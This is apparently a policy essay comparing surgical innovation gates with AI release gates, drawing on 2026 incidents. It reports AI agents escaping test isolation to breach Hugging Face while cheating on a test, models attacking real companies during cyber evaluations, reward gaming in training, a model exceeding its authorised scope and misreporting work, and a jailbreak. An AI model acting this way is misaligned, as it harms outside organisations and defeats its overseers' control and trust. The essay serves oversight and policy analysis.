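The closest surgical parallel to a capability found after release is an established procedure that turns out to work for another condition or type of patient. Doctors first replaced aortic valves through a blood vessel, without opening the chest, in patients who were too ill for open surgery. Over the following years they ran trials in high-risk, then intermediate-risk, then low-risk patients. The technique could probably have helped some of the healthier patients from the start, but nobody had evidence that it would.

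In both fields, a new use calls for some new tests, much as a changed version does. Doctors learned from the earlier trials how to place the valve and what could go wrong, but a healthy 65-year-old has a good alternative in open surgery and needs the valve to last much longer.

The parallel is weaker on control. A heart team has to choose to treat each new type of patient, and colleagues can see it doing so, whereas someone who finds a harmful ability in a model can use it at home and tell nobody. Surgeons also extend a procedure in the hope of helping their patient, but some people who look for new abilities in a model want to hurt others.

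### The Hugging Face break-in

An operation cannot harm a patient before a surgeon first performs it, so the hernia surgeon who practises on cadavers risks only wasted time. AI testing can do harm before a product is released, though until 2026 it was easy to think of it as a precaution that delayed the product but endangered nobody.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the largest known exception. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Copies of one model were working as agents that should have had no contact with each other or the internet, but they found ways to communicate and to get online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity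 tests.

The agents regained internet access within days. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

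Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

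The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. When the agents couldn't find answers where they were supposed to look, they looked elsewhere. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded similar cheating, which became more common during the run.

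The model was more dangerous in testing than it would have been as a released product. Testers often remove the safeguards that customers get so that they can measure what a model can do. After the incident, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI was also not running the monitors that read models' reasoning during these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

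### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been instructed to attack fictional companies and told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model got into a third organisation's system and stopped after concluding that the system was real.

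Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. With six such runs in 141,006, someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records.

The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found an older case, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

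Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, but now blames both. It later concluded that the models had ignored or misread strong evidence that their targets were real, and had been too willing to cause harm to finish a task. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record to make the real-world setting clearer, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

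Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the breach to a configuration error like Anthropic's, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. Google told the Wall Street Journal that the model had stopped each time after identifying the system as real. Google had not announced the incidents because it believed they had not harmed the companies.

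The testing firm Irregular built the environments in both Anthropic's and Google's cases. A mistake by a shared supplier can therefore affect several developers at once, just as a fault in one version of a model affects all its deployers. Giving more outside organisations early access makes a gate more independent, but each of them also has to contain the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions over an internet connection that the testers had deliberately provided.

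### What the developers changed

OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in an evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

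Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and ends the task. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to check that the task can be solved, and to tell the model exactly which systems it may attack. Google worked with Irregular to change its testing process.

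There is some evidence that newer models behave better. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would attack something outside its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But even 300 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, and a developer may start far more than 300 agents in a day. The test also measures a fault OpenAI already knew about. Anthropic has added tests based on its own incidents and expects that other gaps remain.

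### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing before release did stop one model that year, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI held it back in late September because it did not stay well enough within its authorised scope and, according to Bloomberg, because of how it reported its work to users. These behavioural faults were much like those in the summer's incidents and could have hurt a customer who let the model work unattended. OpenAI gave up a planned release from its leading product line while competing closely with Anthropic, so the decision probably hurt its business.

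This is good evidence that a gate at release can work even when the company runs it. It is one case, though, and OpenAI set the standard, judged the results and could have decided otherwise. OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted, which is a vaguer reason than failing a published limit. Holding the model back also protected only future customers. If an agent goes outside its permitted scope and enters an organisation's systems during training or internal use, cancelling its release does not help that organisation.

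### Where the first gate would have to stand

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a gate at release would never have examined it. Anthropic also has an internal model that it does not plan to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that this model, which Anthropic disclosed in August, is more capable than Mythos 5. Even the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced after the Hugging Face incident, covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

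The first gate would have to come before a developer lets a highly capable model use tools in training or testing. The model's safety is still unknown at that point because the tests haven't been done. A reviewer could still check whether the test environment would contain a model somewhat stronger than the last one, whether anyone is monitoring it, and who can switch it off. High-containment laboratories are a better comparison here than operating theatres, because they have to show that their containment is adequate before staff handle a dangerous virus.

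One objection is that OpenAI had already tested and validated the environment its agents escaped from. They got out through flaws nobody knew about, so a single inspection beforehand would probably have approved it. The gate would more likely have worked in early July, days before the break-in began, when the tests had stopped for repairs and OpenAI had to decide whether to resume. One team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the repairs did not know how much the agents were communicating. Someone with all that information and the authority to refuse could have kept the tests from resuming.

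A model in training is also hard to gate because its weights keep changing, but developers save copies that they can test or return to. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, then resumed from an earlier copy. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. These checks did not prevent the later incidents, and Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings.

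Such a gate would slow research, and applying it to every small experiment would be wasteful. Developers could limit it to the models most able to break out by setting a capability threshold, like the one OpenAI uses for monitoring, which covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer would then need to decide separately whether to let its own staff use the model for everyday work, as OpenAI now does for Astra with an alignment evaluation. A gate at release would still be necessary, because millions of customers will ask for things the developer's staff never tried and connect the model to tools the staff never had.

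## No individual operator whose skill can be built up and checked

Customers differ in how well they use a released model, much as surgeons differ in how well they perform a new operation. In surgery, staging includes building up each surgeon's skill and checking it before the operation spreads. An AI model has no surgeon, so a gate on its release might not be able to rely on a competent operator, depending on who counts as the operator.

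### A measured learning curve

Surgeons who remove a cancerous oesophagus through small incisions usually join what remains of it to the stomach. In the Ivor Lewis version of the operation, they make the join inside the chest, where a leak can be devastating. *Learning curve and postoperative outcomes of minimally invasive esophagectomy* reviews 22 studies of how surgeons learn this and related operations. The largest covered 646 patients at four busy hospitals. The join leaked in 18.8 per cent of patients during the learning period, which lasted 119 operations, and in 4.5 per cent afterwards. The researchers estimated that 36 patients, about a tenth of those treated during the learning period, had leaks that a fully proficient surgeon would have avoided, a harm surgeons call learning-associated morbidity.

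Other studies in the review put the learning curve at 20 to 175 operations. Most were small and limited to a single hospital, and a study of 40 patients cannot detect a curve longer than 40 operations. Only two corrected for differences between patients, even though surgeons may take on harder cases as they gain confidence.

The length of the learning curve also depends on what is measured. Two studies that timed Ivor Lewis operations found learning curves of 40 and 54 cases, less than half the number that the largest study found for leaks. In the invented hernia repair, operating times levelled off after about a dozen repairs, but the surgeons might still have been causing avoidable complications.

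### How staging handles beginners

One purpose of IDEAL's stage 2b is to find out how long an operation takes to learn. *Tailoring study design to each stage of surgical innovation* (Hirst, Cook and colleagues, 2013) adds that the designers of the later trial must decide who will perform the operation.

Suppose a surgeon at a seventh hospital wants to offer the flap repair. An experienced colleague assists with the first five operations and can take over. The surgeon must complete 12 repairs before treating patients in the trial, and then at least 20 a year to stay in practice. The hospital keeps a separate CUSUM chart for this surgeon, so colleagues' good results cannot hide a run of failures.

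A surgeon's complication rate is hard to judge from 12 operations. A surgeon with a true rate of 10 per cent, twice the acceptable rate in the earlier example, has a 28 per cent chance of completing all 12 without a complication. Supervision is useful partly because an expert can see poor technique before it injures anybody.

Some evidence suggests that supervision shortens the learning curve. In one comparison in the review, a surgeon who had developed a standard procedure became faster after 44 cases, while a second surgeon, supervised by the first, did so after 17. *Structured surgical training in minimally invasive esophagectomy* describes a trainee who worked with an experienced surgeon and completed the curve within 45 cases. *Structured surgical training in minimally invasive esophagectomy (MIE) increases textbook outcome* found no notable difference in complications over the 191 operations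 it covered. These results come from very few surgeons, and the second hospital also recommends choosing trainees' patients selectively. The review finds little robust evidence on what makes learning safer.

### Three candidates for the operator

A surgeon decides how to operate, carries out the operation and is responsible for it. With AI, no single person or system does all of this. When a hospital uses an AI note-taker, the model writes the draft. The deployer, which may be the hospital or the company that sells the note-taker, writes the model's instructions and designs the interface. The doctor, as the end user, decides whether the draft is accurate enough to sign.

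### The model: one correction for every copy

Each surgeon has to learn a new operation separately. In an invented example, 100 surgeons take one up, and each has a complication rate 6 percentage points higher than normal over the first 20 cases. That makes 1.2 extra complications per surgeon, or 120 in all. Correcting one surgeon's technique does not correct the others', and every new surgeon adds another 1.2.

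Suppose 100 hospitals start using a note-taker with a fault that causes serious omissions in 6 per cent of its drafts. If each hospital produces 20 drafts a day, there are 120 faulty drafts on the first day. The total stays at 120 if the developer corrects the fault that evening, but reaches 3,600 if the correction takes 30 days. Hospitals that buy the product after the correction never have the problem. Until then, the model's thousandth draft is no better than its first, because its weights do not change within a version. Central correction is a large advantage over separate learning, but only if somebody finds the fault quickly and the correction does not introduce another.

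The fault may be harder to find because testers have no better operator to compare against. When one surgeon's repairs fail three times as often as those of colleagues with similar patients, the hospital has reason to suspect the surgeon rather than the flap. Every copy of the note-taker has the same fault, so an omission rate of 6 per cent may look like the best the technology can do. Testers can still compare its drafts with those of an earlier version, a rival model or a doctor. These comparisons can show that the product is poor, but not how well the same version would perform with a better operator.

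### The deployer: different results from the same model

Deployers are more like surgeons, since they can get different results from the same model. Suppose two hospitals use the same version of the note-taker, and the signed notes omit an allergy in 1 per cent of cases at one hospital and 4 per cent at the other. The difference could come from the patients, the instructions or the way doctors check the drafts. If the patients are similar, the hospital with more omissions can probably learn from the other.

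A product's design can affect how carefully people check its output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which they reviewed an AI's plans. The researchers tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make people stop and think before accepting an answer. Participants' familiarity with AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgements, but the design of the steps was the main influence on over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Asking people to analyse the plan's argument seemed to work better than asking them to test hypotheses about it, and combining several steps may have been useless or even harmful. A deployer that adds as many warnings as possible could therefore make its product less safe.

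Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend usability testing before a health product's wide release, to allow for users' initial learning curves. They compare monitoring after release with hospitals' reviews of their clinicians' work. They expect users to keep changing their prompts and expectations as they gain experience. A deployer's results could therefore change even if the version stays the same, and a single pilot would not detect the change.

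### Do users get better with practice?

The user's skill can make a large difference to the result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent, and those without scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained little from its ability. Models have improved since, but testing a model alone can still overestimate what its users will achieve.

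There is some evidence that people get better at using AI with experience. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* on learning curves (2026) compared people who had used Claude for at least six months with newer users, using data from one week in February. The experienced group's conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 points more often when the comparison was limited to people doing the same narrow tasks. Claude itself judged whether a conversation had succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been different from the start, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

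*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which followed the same roughly 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, is less encouraging. Individual users' task completion rose by only 0 to 2 per cent. Frequent users completed more tasks, but they had behaved differently from other users even early on, which makes it more likely that much of Anthropic's gap reflects who keeps using a model. The study is not decisive, because the AI that classified tasks as complete often disagreed with human raters, and many of the tasks were simple factual searches that leave little room for improvement.

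Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that 7,955 chatbot users settled into habitual ways of wording requests within a few sessions. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began experimenting again. The researchers measured wording, not whether people got better answers. Like Hicke and Tomlinson, they note that little research has followed individual users as they learn.

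Teaching may work better than practice alone. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), professional software developers spent an hour with an AI tutor, and their average prompt score rose from 63.0 to 71.7. Their years of programming experience had almost no relation to their starting scores, so experience in a profession is a poor substitute for experience with a model. But the grader used the same model and set-up as the tutor's evaluator, so the developers may have learned to write prompts that this particular grader scores highly. Better prompts also don't necessarily produce better software.

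### Novices in a biology laboratory

User skill also matters when a developer tests for dangerous abilities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks representing the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

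The models may still have helped with some of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with models also tended to get further through the tasks. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

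All participants received four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, so the trial did not measure the effect of training. Among those given access to models, heavier use did not predict success in cell culture, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting expertise than the participants had, and that novices may not recognise wrong answers. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Struggling participants may have asked the models for more help, which would hide a benefit of heavier use, and the models often gave wrong answers in a task that involved assembling DNA.

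If lack of skill did hold the participants back, the same models could become more dangerous as people learn to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and newer models may give different results. A release gate for dangerous abilities therefore needs tests with skilled users as well as novices. Tests with novices show what typical beginners can do now, but the most capable attacker matters more when one success could be catastrophic.

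### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Getting useful answers from a model is a different skill from rejecting bad ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group whose advice had no errors. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because both groups had it.

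Expertise in the subject offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so the drop may differ with a real product.

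In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors were also less likely than lay people to follow an AI's wrong label, with over-reliance rates of 66 and 75.5 per cent. But the groups did not differ significantly when they saw only the AI's reasoning. An experienced professional is therefore a safer check on a model than a beginner, but still misses many errors.

### Supervised first cases for users

A model does not learn within one version, but its deployers and users do, so the claim that AI has no learning by individual operators is only partly true. Users seem to learn slowly and unevenly, and organisations rarely record each person's learning as a hospital can for a surgeon. Some of what users learn may also go out of date. A doctor who learns that an AI note-taker tends to omit allergies will check for them, but the next version may omit drug doses instead.

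A hospital could still adapt supervised first cases to the note-taker. Each doctor could check their first 50 drafts against recordings of the consultations, if the patients agree. A colleague could add ten errors to practice drafts and count how many the doctor catches. That count would measure over-reliance more directly than hours of training or the number of notes signed. After a change of version, the hospital could run a shorter check aimed at the new version's known faults.

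Such checks would be much harder for an open chatbot with over a billion users. Its developer could test each version with a sample of ordinary users, instead of relying on expert testers, and improve the interface where people accept wrong answers. It could also offer everyone a tutorial. But a hospital can stop a doctor who misses eight of the ten errors from using the note-taker, whereas the chatbot's developer usually doesn't know how well a particular user checks its answers.

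## No profession with the power to license

A hospital can bar a doctor from using a note-taker, but other bodies hold the other powers over doctors, such as licensing. Nobody needs a licence to build an AI model, and no professional body can strike off an AI engineer. But licensing mostly isn't what holds back new surgical operations, so its absence doesn't mean that AI can't have the last part of a gate, a decider who can refuse the next stage.

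### Which body can refuse a new operation

The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors in Britain, and state medical boards license them in the United States. The licence covers medicine as a whole and lists no operations, so the surgeon who invented the flap repair does not need a new one to perform it. The licence would also allow a dermatologist to try it. Both countries have procedures to suspend or strike off a dangerous surgeon, usually after a complaint, but these do not stop other doctors from performing the same operation.

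Specialist certification is narrower but doesn't act as a gate either. A British surgeon needs a place on the GMC's specialist register to hold a permanent consultant post in the National Health Service (NHS). In the United States, private bodies such as the American Board of Surgery certify surgeons. The law does not require their certificates, although many hospitals do. In both countries, certification shows that the surgeon completed recognised training, probably years before anyone devised the flap.

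The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) reviews the evidence on individual new surgical procedures and may advise NHS hospitals to use a procedure only in research, or not at all. But NICE does not license procedures, so a hospital can depart from its guidance.

American hospitals give each surgeon "privileges", a list of the procedures the surgeon may perform there, and can require supervised cases before adding a new one. NHS surgeons are supposed to get their hospital's approval before trying a procedure that is new to them. A hospital can enforce a refusal because it controls the operating theatre and employs the nurses, but the refusal applies only at that hospital, and another one across town may agree. A research ethics committee can also refuse, but only if the surgeon presents the work as research.

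These powers can all fail together. The breast surgeon Ian Paterson performed "cleavage-sparing" mastectomies, an unrecognised operation that left behind tissue in which cancer could return. He operated in both NHS and private hospitals. Colleagues at his NHS hospital raised concerns from 2003, but the hospital did not exclude him until 2011, and the GMC did not suspend him until 2012.

Stopping a procedure nationwide is easier when one organisation runs most of the hospitals. In July 2018 the NHS in England paused the use of vaginal mesh for stress incontinence after women reported severe and lasting injuries. The surgeons kept their licences, and the mesh was still legal to sell.

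If anyone decides whether a new operation can move to the next stage, it is therefore usually a hospital. An AI developer acts as both surgeon and hospital, because it invents the model and controls the computers that run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

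A hospital committee is not fully independent either, since it belongs to the organisation that employs the surgeon. But a hospital that rejects the flap loses almost nothing, because it can still repair hernias with mesh. A developer that holds back a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, has much more to lose and can't be relied on to do so every time.

### Who could stop a release in December 2026

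The US government's scheme for examining models is voluntary. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are skilled enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order forbids reading the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

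A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the government finds. But the order left agencies' existing powers under other laws intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to impose the export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), citing the Centre for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the department required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

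Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, traces the order to a warning from Amazon, which had found a jailbreak that seemed to give Fable the abilities of the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Later in June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models.

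The episode shows that a government can take a leading model offline within hours without a licensing system. But the order had serious defects as a gate. It came days after Fable's release, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Export controls were also a poor legal basis because they restrict only foreigners' access. If Anthropic could have sorted its customers by nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, including any who knew the jailbreak.

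In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) distinguishes a governance process from a "reservation of discretion". A governance process has public thresholds and time limits, decisions that outsiders can understand, and someone accountable for those decisions. She notes that export rules on encryption long used a public threshold for key length, even though the government kept its assessment methods secret. The White House, by contrast, has decided not to publish its framework for AI models. She also suspects that companies cooperate with the voluntary scheme because resisting would be worse for them, which may be why OpenAI agreed to a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did not want such previews to become the norm.

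A Semafor columnist, in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, is less troubled by the secrecy because he thinks nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He sees the real use of early access as giving the government a head start on new cyber abilities. That head start may well be worth having, but a scheme designed to provide it could succeed without ever holding back a dangerous model.

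The European Commission has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and, under Article 93, require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission does not approve models before release. A developer has to notify it of a model above the systemic-risk threshold, and can then release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission's power is more like a regulator's power to recall a faulty hip implant than a hospital's power to refuse an operation.

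California and Illinois rely on disclosure and outside auditing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. An auditor can help establish whether a company kept its promises, but that does not by itself give anyone the power to block the company's next release.

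### What the bills in Congress would change

At the start of December, a developer in the United States still needed nobody's permission to release a model. Members of Congress had proposed several ways to change this, but none had become law. Four proposals differ on who would decide. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. MeriTalk covers the American AI Security Act of 10 November, and Broadband Breakfast covers the AI Kill Switch Act. The fourth is a private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Business Today describes it, citing Politico.

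| Proposal | Who decides | On what test | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, with review by a federal court | A present or impending risk that the model helps cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident of a listed kind | At any time. Provisional orders last 45 days and final ones 90, renewable on a new finding |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Before release and after substantial modifications. The NSA has 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
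| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A serious incident of a listed kind has occurred | After the incident |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control | At any time |

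Only the American AI Security Act would create a stage gate, because a developer would have to wait for the NSA and then generally carry out its recommendations. Under the other measures, a developer may proceed until an official makes a case against the model.

If the NSA missed its review deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. American drug law once had the same weakness. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. In 1962, Congress began requiring the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold. Automatic release does protect developers from endless delay, which matters when they release versions 10 to 12 weeks apart and a full 60-day review would take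 up most of that interval. But if the agency had too few testers, models could be released before their reviews were finished.

The emergency brakes have a different weakness, which is how much an official must prove to use them. A hospital can refuse the flap repair because the evidence for it is thin. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify a finding of imminent catastrophe at a hearing if the developer asked for one. None of the faults that troubled developers in 2025 and 2026 would clearly have met that standard. GPT-4o's flattery fell far short of it, and GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorised scope probably fell short too. Even the Hugging Face break-in caused far less than $1 billion of damage. An official could have argued that a much larger attack was about to follow, but would have needed evidence.

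In one respect, the FRONTIER Act goes further than a gate at release, because its orders could also cover a model's development and internal use. It would have applied to the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, while the AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have.

Anthropic's draft protects developers the most. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by persuading a judge, while all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model. If that is right, the department could not have ordered June's shutdown alone, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in preventing another one. Requiring a judge's approval would also make it harder for politicians to punish companies they dislike, which was one of Londoño's fears about an approval agency. But it would be slower, because the department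 would have to assemble a case while people were still using the model.

The company had sounded tougher in June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* reports that the company used its policy framework to ask the government to block or discourage the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The draft still includes blocking, but with a high standard of proof.

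Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce official would license private "independent verification organisations", but not engineers. Every developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would have to retain one of these organisations. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators make much the same judgment, but a company cannot sell a drug that fails, whereas a developer could still release a model that failed unless the verifier also found an imminent catastrophic risk. In that case, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

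Other proposals go further or are less complete. The SAFE AI Act, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but its sponsors have published only an outline. Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would stop all advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard.

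Congress may act in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would still need many Republican votes to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each house. Some Republicans are interested. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk.

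The two parties disagree about state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws stay in force. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

### Licensing the people who build models

All these proposals leave the decision to officials, judges or inspectors. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma instead proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical standards for each field and discipline its own members, as doctors do. She argues that many AI harms begin with engineering decisions made by people who do not know how to build a safer system or whose employers do not want them to. In her view, governments lack the expertise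 to correct these decisions and move too slowly, and people who sue technology companies rarely win.

The best argument for licensing engineers is that it would strengthen the position of one who wants to object. At present, a manager can overrule the engineer or find someone more willing. That would be harder if every qualified replacement risked losing a licence by going ahead. The expert testers whom OpenAI overruled on the GPT-4o update might have pressed their concerns further with a professional duty to record an objection and some protection from dismissal.

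One difficulty for Sharma's proposal is that firms, rather than individual engineers, release models. If a surgeon refuses to operate, the operation does not happen. But hundreds of people build a frontier model, each responsible for a small part, and executives decide when to release it. The engineers who trained GPT-4o on users' ratings could each have followed reasonable practice and still together produced a model that flattered users.

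European medicines law requires a manufacturer to employ a "qualified person", who certifies each batch before sale and is personally responsible for doing so. AI law could likewise require a named, licensed engineer to sign for each version of a model. This would be only a partial solution, because the qualified person checks each batch against an agreed specification. No such specification exists for a general-purpose AI model, so a company could pick an engineer who would readily approve it.

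Software engineering has long lacked agreed practice. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, the leading American society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers because it considered the step premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. An American licensing exam for software engineers ran from 2013 to 2019 and drew fewer than a hundred candidates. AI engineering is younger and changes faster. An examiner could test whether a candidate knows how to isolate a test environment, but nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliably honest, so an exam could not test for that skill.

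American states began licensing doctors in the nineteenth century, when many treatments were useless, and the profession improved its methods later. Supporters can cite this history in reply, but licensing did not make those treatments effective in the meantime.

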